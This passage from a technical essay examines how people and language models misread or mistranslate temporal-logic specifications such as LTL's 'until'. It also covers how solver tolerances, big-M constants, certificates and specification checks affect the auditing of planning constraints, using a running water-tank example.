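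The overall accuracy of 65 per cent is not directly comparable with the 45 per cent in the first experiment. Guessing would score 33 per cent with the three answers in the first experiment and 50 per cent with the two in the later one. In the first experiment, a participant could also recognise that a specification was invalid and still lose the point by choosing the wrong reason. The later specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and the later average leaves out eight people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so it is unclear how general the bias towards approval is.

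Their experiment cannot show how well people understand until, because they left the operator out for simplicity. (Their appendix does define it, but with the two conditions swapped, the same slip that Kurtz and Lin made.)

### How people misread until

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied smaller tasks that need no map. They began the project after attending a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years they surveyed students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether particular trajectories satisfied a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the work to finite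 trajectories and more groups. Because the questions varied, the rows of this table are only roughly comparable:

| Participants | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Embedded-systems students, 2022 | 39% | 63% |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
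| Attendees of a symposium on temporal logic for AI, 2023 | 20% | 34% |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2024 | 16% | 25% |

Every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when reading them. The symposium attendees included leading researchers, yet they did worse than the students of self-programming agents. Many attendees completed the survey in a 15-minute slot, while the students did it as homework after a lecture on the subject.

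One of two common misreadings of until was that "φ until ψ" can be true even if ψ never becomes true. About half of the students in 2021, nine of the eleven students in 2022 and two of the researchers made this mistake. Wolper defined the operator this way, so a reader could make the mistake simply by having learned from a different text.

The other misreading is that φ has to become false when ψ becomes true. Under this reading, the tank's level would have to rise above 8 at the step when the valve opens, and a plan that keeps it at 7 throughout would fail. (Greenman and colleagues call this mistake "ExclusiveU", but it is unrelated to the exclusive definition of until.) English encourages this mistake, as two sentences in Prasad, Greenman and colleagues' talk *Eventually, Understanding* show. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then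 stops, but "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" does not mean that the robot must leave as soon as the battery is full.

### Formulas that look right

Many wrong formulas read like reasonable English. These come from the 2024 study:

| Requirement | Wrong formula | What the wrong formula means | A correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on at exactly one step | eventually (red and next always not red) | red is on at least once and eventually stays off | not red until (red and next always not red) |
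| Green is on for zero or more steps, then off for good | (always green) until (always not green) | green is never on | green until always not green |
| Blue is on at two or more steps | (eventually blue) until (eventually blue) | blue is on at least once | eventually (blue and next eventually blue) |
| Red is never on for three steps in a row | always not next next next red | red is off from step 3 onwards | always not (red and next red and next next red) |

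The first mistake was the most common of the four, made by fourteen people, including some of the symposium attendees. They seem to have read "eventually" to mean the first step at which red is on, but the formula allows any such step. If red is on at steps 0, 3 and 5 and then stays off, step 5 satisfies the condition. The last formula in the table allows what it was supposed to forbid, because red can be on at steps 0, 1 and 2.

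People who study these errors can make them too. The 2022 paper lists "(always red) until not red" as a common mistake and wrongly describes it as unsatisfiable. Any trajectory with the red light off at step 0 satisfies it, because "until" places no condition on its first part if the second is already true.

A finite horizon can also change what a formula means. For example, on an infinite trajectory, a red light that blinks forever satisfies "whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that". On a finite trajectory, red can never be on, because each time it is on, it must be on again two steps later, and the trajectory eventually ends. Several participants in the 2024 study thought the formula only required the trajectory to have at least three steps. A planner given this formula over a fixed horizon would keep the light off throughout.

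Some people also assume an "always" that the formula does not contain. "Always (if the alarm sounds, the valve is open)" requires an open valve only at steps when the alarm sounds, but a reader may think the valve must stay open forever after the first alarm. This was the most frequent type of mistake in the LTL Tutor, an online tool that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. The tool creates the wrong options for its multiple-choice questions by applying known misconceptions to a correct formula, so each wrong option corresponds to a particular misunderstanding. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. The tutor selects questions that target each user's weaknesses, so this error rate does not measure how well people in general understand LTL.

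People judge single trajectories more accurately than whole specifications. The symposium attendees got 8 per cent of the trajectory questions wrong, and the students of self-programming agents got 2 to 3 per cent wrong. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trajectory questions from the 2022 paper and also found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. But violations were harder to recognise in those questions too. In one round, participants shown a trajectory that violated the formula did not give significantly more right answers than wrong ones.

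### Structured English and patterns

A list of ready-made sentences can help engineers avoid such mistakes. Dwyer and colleagues collected more than 500 temporal properties in the 1990s and found that a few patterns, such as "S precedes P" and "P is absent between Q and S", covered most of them. Each pattern has a fixed translation into temporal logic. The rule for language-model agents from an earlier section becomes "authentication precedes access to data". Its author does not have to decide which version of "until" to use, because the people who compiled the patterns already chose one.

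Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, ran a controlled experiment in which 215 participants wrote specifications in LTL, in patterns or in a language for processing streams of events. Czepa and colleagues report that specifications written with patterns were more often correct overall, although more advanced participants seemed to do equally well with the event language.

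This is good evidence that patterns help people write requirements. It is less clear that they help people check requirements, since the indented English in Siu and colleagues' experiment did not improve accuracy. But that format translated the symbols one by one, and a pattern that summarises a whole formula could work better. The benefit does not depend on temporal logic, because an operations researcher could just as easily attach the sentence "authentication precedes access to data" to an indexed constraint.

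### Formulas written by language models

Language models can now draft formulas from ordinary English, so people would only have to check them. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the drafts are right. On an older set of sentences generated from a grammar, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the reference formula 66 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 52 per cent. A small model that the researchers trained for the task reached 81 per cent.

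They also built a harder benchmark that resembles real engineering requirements. The model might have to convert "within half an hour" to 1,800 seconds, or "above 10,000 ft" to 3,048 metres. On the English part, a version of the small model that could call a calculator and a unit converter matched the reference formula in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for DeepSeek-V4, 26 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 per cent for GPT-5.4.

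Automatic matching is too strict, because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing. When people checked 100 of the English cases, Claude Opus 4.7 and the specialised model were each correct in 53 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4 in 50 per cent. Results were similar on about 200 requirements that people had written without templates. Newer models may do better. These figures also depend on the checkers reading STL correctly. If they tended to approve what they saw, the true error rate would be higher.

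Ye and colleagues report that the general-purpose models often invented operators, mishandled conversions or used the wrong signal. The last two errors would also occur in writing constraints. The study covers only STL, so it does not show whether the models would make fewer mistakes when writing an optimisation model.

People may be able to correct such drafts without reading any formulas. Prasad and colleagues describe a method in which a language model generates several candidate formulas and software looks for trajectories that satisfy some candidates but not others. A person then says which of these should be allowed. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", one candidate might be "red, and eventually always not red" and another "not red until (red and next always not red)". A trajectory in which red is on only in the second state violates the first candidate and satisfies the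 second. Anyone who understands the requirement would allow this trajectory, which counts against the first candidate.

In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL classified a median of 8 to 13 trajectories when choosing among 3 to 9 candidate formulas. This task suits people because they judge single trajectories while software does the search. However, if every candidate contains the same mistake, they all classify the trajectories that would reveal it the same way, so the person never sees those trajectories. Adding variants based on known misconceptions can reduce this risk.

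To find a trajectory that satisfies one candidate specification but not the other, the software has to negate one of them. Temporal formulas are easier to negate than one-sided constraints.

### Would people do better with constraints?

None of these experiments gave people the same requirement both as a formula and as constraints. The experiments by Czepa and colleagues compared temporal languages with one another, as did an earlier experiment on reading specifications, *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*. The evidence therefore shows that people find temporal specifications hard to check, but not whether they would find constraints easier or harder to check.

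Either result is plausible. A reader can check a tank trajectory directly against the formula, but to check it against the encoding they have to try different values for z_0 to z_3. However, the inequalities make explicit some points about "until" that readers often get wrong, such as whether the valve has to open. Constraints can also lead to their own mistakes, for example in the indices.

A fair experiment would need at least three versions of each requirement: a temporal formula, indexed constraints as a modeller would write them, and plain English as a baseline. The requirements should include some that suit temporal logic, such as a nested until, and some that suit constraints, such as an energy budget. Verification engineers and operations researchers would both need to use both notations, because otherwise the experiment might only measure who had more training.

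The tasks should separate skills that the existing studies combine. Participants could first judge single trajectories, then look for an unwanted trajectory that the specification allows, and finally look for a planted mistake. Researchers should report wrongly approved specifications separately from wrongly rejected ones, since an average hides the difference and a wrong approval is usually more dangerous. If each notation were tested on a separate group and scores varied as much as in the two STL experiments, the researchers would need about 35 to 65 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

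## What can an auditor check with a formula that a constraint system does not offer?

Even an auditor who reads a formula correctly still depends on the software that turns it into an answer. An encoder translates the formula into constraints, and a solver either returns a plan or reports that none exists. Errors can enter at every link from intent to answer:

| Link | Possible error | Possible check |
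|---|---|---|
| Intent to formula | the formula allows something nobody wants | generated trajectories for people to judge |
| Formula to constraints | the encoder has a wrong index or uses another definition of until | comparison of the constraints with the formula |
| Constraints to a plan | the solver accepts a plan that breaks the requirement | evaluation of the formula on the plan |
| Constraints to "no plan exists" | the solver misses a plan | a certificate |

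### Evaluating the formula on a plan

To check a plan for the tank, a program can start at step 0 and apply three rules at each step:

1. If the valve is fully open, accept the plan.
2. Otherwise, if the level is above 8, reject the plan.
3. Otherwise, move to the next step, or reject the plan if this was step 3.

For levels 7, 7, 9, 9 with the valve fully open only at step 2, the program passes steps 0 and 1 and accepts at step 2. For levels 7, 9, 7, 7 with the valve fully open at steps 2 and 3, it rejects at step 1. The program uses no binary variables, so the auditor does not have to trust the encoder or the solver. For other formulas, a general evaluator can tabulate the truth value of each subformula at each step, as in the earlier examples.

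The program should calculate the levels itself from the planned valve openings and the tank's equations, because the levels the solver reports may satisfy those equations only approximately. The same rules also work for monitoring the real tank, since each needs only the current measurements.

### When 0.99999 counts as 1

The tank encoding uses M = 4 in limits of the form h ≤ 8 + M(1 − z), but an engineer who does not know the tank's height might choose M = 1,000,000 to be safe. If the solver accepts z = 0.99999 as 1, the limit becomes 8 + 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 18, which is 10 too high.

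The whole encoding can fail this way. If z_3 is 0.99999 and z_0 is 0.00001, the binaries sum to 1, as required, but the limits at steps 0 to 2 are at least 18. The tank can then be full at all three steps with its valve almost completely shut.

Solvers accept such values by default. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default integrality tolerance of 0.00001, the largest distance from a whole number that still counts as whole. AIMMS's *Integrality* gives the same default for the solver CPLEX, and FICO's *MIPTOL* gives half that for Xpress:

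| Solver | Default tolerance | Excess level if M = 1,000,000 | Excess level if M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00004 |
| CPLEX | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00004 |
| Xpress | 0.000005 | 5 | 0.00002 |

The best-known example in Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* is a "trickle flow", where a quantity that should be zero takes a noticeable value because its binary variable is slightly above 0.

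The best remedy is a smaller M. Gurobi also suggests indicator constraints, which express "if z is 1, then h is at most 8" without any M but can take longer to solve. A tighter tolerance reduces the error without removing it. AIMMS warns that if the tolerance is too small, CPLEX may wrongly report that a problem has no solution.

An auditor who substitutes the solver's values into the constraints, using the same tolerances, will find nothing wrong with the faulty plan. The three-rule program rejects it at step 0, where the level is 12 and the valve is not fully open. An evaluator without tolerances may also reject harmless plans, such as one with a level of 8.0000005. To avoid this, the engineer can plan with a limit of 7.99 and check against 8.

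### When no plan exists

If a solver reports that no plan exists, the evaluator has no plan to check. Evaluating a plan also can't confirm that it is optimal, because optimality means that no better plan exists. Safety guarantees often depend on this kind of claim, since a verifier reports that a system is safe when its search finds no violation.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) acknowledges that even state-of-the-art solvers sometimes wrongly report that a problem has no solution. Gurobi demonstrates a related failure on a standard test problem that normally takes 0.03 seconds to solve. A script randomly changes the units of the variables, which should not affect whether a solution exists, but with factors of up to 10^8 the solver reports that the problem is "infeasible or unbounded".

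A certificate lets a simpler program check the claim. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced the VIPR format, in which a certificate is a list of inequalities that each follow from earlier ones by a simple rule:

- **Adding:** multiply inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them, as in Farkas' lemma.
- **Rounding:** if the left side of an "at most" inequality must be a whole number, round the right side down.
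- **Splitting into cases:** derive a conclusion once with z = 0 and once with z = 1, then keep it without either assumption.

The tank's contract from an earlier section provides a small example. The tank starts at 5 or below, receives at most 1 unit per step, and opens its valve only at step 3. To search for a violation, the engineer adds the negated tank formula, with a margin of 0.01. In that encoding, a_3 = 1 means that the valve is not fully open at step 3, b_j = 1 means that the level at step j is above 8, and a_3 + b_0 + b_1 + b_2 must be at least 1. This derivation shows that no violation exists:

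1. Adding the starting level and the inflows gives h_2 ≤ 7.
2. The encoding requires 8.01 b_2 ≤ h_2, so b_2 is at most 7/8.01, or about 0.87.
3. Since b_2 is a whole number, rounding gives b_2 ≤ 0.
4. The same steps give b_0 ≤ 0 and b_1 ≤ 0.
5. The encoding requires v_3 ≤ 1 − 0.01 a_3, and v_3 is 1, so a_3 ≤ 0.
6. Adding these results gives a_3 + b_0 + b_1 + b_2 ≤ 0, which contradicts the requirement that the sum be at least 1.

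The solver does the search, while the checker only has to multiply, add and round.

### Exact solvers and their limits

Almost all mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and produce no certificate that others can check. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a new mode that solves linear problems exactly and can write a VIPR certificate. To save time, it still does most calculations in floating point but rounds in the safe direction. For example, it can take approximate multipliers from a fast linear-programming solver and correct the resulting bound to guarantee that it is valid. It uses exact fractions where this is not enough.

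In a comparison by Hojny and colleagues, the exact mode took about ten times as long as the standard solver on average. Of the 350 benchmark runs that at least one version of the solver finished within two hours, the exact mode finished 161 and the standard solver 342. Writing and checking the certificate at most doubles the exact mode's running time.

The certificate also doesn't cover presolve, the step in which a solver simplifies the problem before the main search, for example by removing redundant constraints. VIPR cannot yet express the reasons for these changes, so the certificate applies only to the simplified problem. If presolve wrongly removes every valid plan, a correct certificate can show that the simplified problem has no solution even though the original has one. Turning presolve off should fix this, but it makes hard problems even slower to solve.

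Another format, VeriPB, can certify presolve for problems that contain only 0-1 variables and whole-number coefficients. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) describes this as a first step towards verifying the whole solving process. In tests reported in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0*, writing these proofs made presolve 27 to 54 per cent slower. The method would suit a software agent's plan if it contained only yes-or-no actions, but not the tank example, because the tank's levels are real numbers.

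Even the checker needs an exact specification. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found ambiguities in the description of VIPR and removed them by rewriting its rules as a logical formula. Hojny and colleagues report that a machine-verified VIPR checker now exists.

### Does the certificate cover the right problem?

Even a valid certificate proves nothing about the tank if its constraints are wrong. Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj (2018), in *Chvátal's Conjecture Holds for Ground Sets of Seven Elements*, dealt with this when they used exact SCIP to prove a case of a conjecture about families of sets. They wrote a second program, in the proof assistant Coq, that built the constraints independently and compared them with those in the certificate file. The program took less than 5 seconds, while checking the certificates took up to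 21 minutes. The largest certificate, for a problem with 255 variables, was 21 gigabytes, but a better formulation of the same question reduced it to 163 megabytes.

Ammann raises the same concern about proofs that pass between organisations. A regulator who receives a proof from a supplier needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

An auditor can check the constraints against a temporal formula. Suppose the level at each step is either 7 or 9 and the valve is either shut or fully open. This gives 256 trajectories over steps 0 to 3, and a program can test them all. It runs the evaluator on each trajectory, then fixes that trajectory in the constraints and uses the solver to check whether any choice of binaries satisfies them. The tank formula accepts 170 trajectories, but an encoder that uses the inclusive definition of until accepts only 85, so the comparison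 reveals the error. This test would also have exposed the misprinted constraints in the paper by Karaman and colleagues, because it includes the levels 7, 7, 9, 9.

The tested levels should include boundary values. If M is 3 instead of 4, the encoding wrongly limits the level to 11 when it should impose no limit, but all 256 tests still pass. Adding levels of 8 and 12 gives 4,096 tests, some of which fail.

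Such tests cannot cover every trajectory. To check that the constraints are strict enough, software can search for a trajectory that satisfies them but violates the formula. To check that they are not too strict, it has to show that every trajectory satisfying the formula has a choice of binaries that satisfies the constraints. For the tank, it is enough to set z_k to 1 at the first step when the valve is fully open, and the other binaries to 0.

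### Evaluators with machine-checked proofs

The evaluator could also contain errors. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) present an STL evaluator that they specified in the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle generates the program from the specification, which avoids hand-coding mistakes. The tool also calculates the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula, and they prove that a positive margin implies the formula is true and a negative margin implies it is false. It calculates how the margin responds to small changes as well, and a neural network can use both results to learn to satisfy the formula.

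Their until is inclusive, so their tool would accept only 85 of the 256 tank trajectories. The tool was carefully verified, but its definition of until is not the one the tank formula uses here.

Chevallier and colleagues' printed algorithm also differs from their printed definition when no measurement falls within a time window. Suppose a sensor takes readings only at times 0 and 5, and the requirement is "always h at most 8 within 2 to 3". The requirement is true under the definition, because no reading violates it, but the algorithm returns false. Rejecting a trajectory with missing data may well be safer, but they describe the two versions as equivalent. Their printed proof about margins uses the algorithm's version, so it does not establish which version a user intended.

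GradSTL evaluates one trajectory at a time and does not translate formulas into constraints. Verifying a translator would require proving that, for every formula and trajectory, some assignment of the binary variables satisfies the constraints exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. This equivalence fails at the boundary for encodings that put a margin around strict inequalities, so the theorem would have to exclude trajectories within the margin.

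### Checking the specification itself

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as verification scales up, so she wants auditing tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can decide whether a specification for an AI-written program is correct, though software can help check it.

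A system can satisfy a requirement vacuously, that is, for an uninteresting reason. "Whenever the alarm sounds, the valve is fully open" is true if the alarm never sounds. This would happen if an engineer set the alarm to sound at a level of 12.5 in a tank that is 12 high. To detect this, software replaces "the valve is fully open" with "false" and repeats the proof. If the proof still succeeds, it does not depend on the valve condition. Software can test each part of a formula this way. A vacuous result is not always a mistake, since a good controller may keep the alarm from ever sounding, but someone should know about it.

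An auditor can check **consistency**, meaning that at least one trajectory satisfies all the requirements and the model together. This check is most important for assumptions. If one assumption limits the inflow to 1 and another requires it to reach 2, no environment satisfies both, and a proof that relies on them can establish any guarantee.

When requirements conflict, SCIP 10.0 and Gurobi can find a small set of constraints that cannot all hold but would have a solution if any one were removed. This narrows down the problem, but the engineer still has to trace those inequalities back to the requirements.

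Buyukkocak and Aksaray repair the formula instead. If a robot has to reach a region between steps 5 and 10 but cannot get there before step 15, their method extends the deadline to 15. It can also shorten the period for which an "always" must hold, or drop a task that would need more relaxation than the user allows. A tool that only loosens the numbers in the expanded constraints would move the region's boundary and keep the deadline. Their method uses a mixed-integer program, but the result is a revised requirement that people can discuss. The method does not cover "until", because that operator can be relaxed in several ways.

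Software can also generate examples by searching for extreme trajectories that the formula allows. A search for the highest tank levels finds a trajectory in which the level stays at 12 and the valve is open only at step 0. An engineer who sees this may realise that the formula should require the valve to stay open until the level falls.

Lahiri describes a systematic way to find such omissions, which takes behaviour that the user has approved and alters it to see whether the specification notices. For the tank, start with levels 7, 7, 9, 9 and the valve fully open only at step 2, and make five changes one at a time:

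| Change | Does the formula still hold? |
|---|---|
| Level at step 0 becomes 12 | no |
| Level at step 1 becomes 12 | no |
| Level at step 2 becomes 12 | yes |
| Level at step 3 becomes 12 | yes |
| Valve stays shut at step 2 | no |

The formula detects three of the five changes. The other two raise the question of whether the user would accept a full tank once the valve has opened.

The method has found mistakes that experts missed. In one example, a program had to return the elements that two lists have in common. A language model wrote a specification requiring every returned element to be in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". But the specification didn't require the program to return every common element, so a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it. Lahiri reports that automated checks found this omission and identified other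 specifications that people had labelled wrongly.

He also describes TiCoder, a tool that shows users test cases for which several AI-written programs give different results and prompts them to say which results are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and did not involve temporal formulas, but Prasad and colleagues' method for choosing between candidate formulas relies on the same kind of question.

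**Comparing versions.** Checking whether one specification implies another, as described earlier, can also show what an edit changed. Suppose an engineer changes "until v reaches 1" to "until v reaches 0.9". Software finds a trajectory that only the new version allows, in which the valve never opens beyond 0.95, and none that only the old version allows, so the edit only weakens the requirement. Ammann wants the tools that store specifications to make this kind of comparison, so that when two people's changes conflict, the software identifies the violated constraint instead of just showing the text differences.

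### Could an operations researcher do the same?

An operations researcher can reply that good modelling practice already provides most of these checks. A modeller can name each constraint after its requirement, which makes a report of conflicting constraints easy to trace. Solvers already help find conflicts and test for redundant constraints. A programmer who knows no temporal logic can write the three-rule tank checker in a few lines of ordinary code.

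This reply is largely right. A hand-written checker would catch the faulty plan with z = 0.99999 just as well, and a certificate works the same way whether the constraints came from a formula or a modeller. Ordinary code can also check an energy budget, which standard STL cannot express.

The checker helps because it states the requirement independently of the encoding. Someone who has only the constraints cannot tell whether the limit on h_2 should apply when the valve opens at step 2, because the constraints are the only statement of the requirement. If a separate checker disagrees with the constraints, at least one of them is wrong. A formula has the same role, but a project with 40 temporal requirements needs only one evaluator for all of them, instead of 40 checkers that each need a review. Software can also negate a formula, compare it with another and test it for vacuity. It can do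 this for ordinary code only if the code is simple enough to analyse, for example if it uses only "and", "or", "not" and loops over time steps, and code restricted in this way is close to a temporal logic.

However, an auditor who tests the encoding against the formula will miss any mistake that the encoder and the evaluator share. If the same team wrote both with the inclusive until, the two would agree on all 256 tests and the tank's specification would still be wrong. The formula should therefore come with the definition of its operators and a few trajectories that people have marked as acceptable or not. For the tank, it would be enough to include the levels 7, 7, 9, 9 with the valve fully open only at step 2, marked "acceptable", to expose this mistake.
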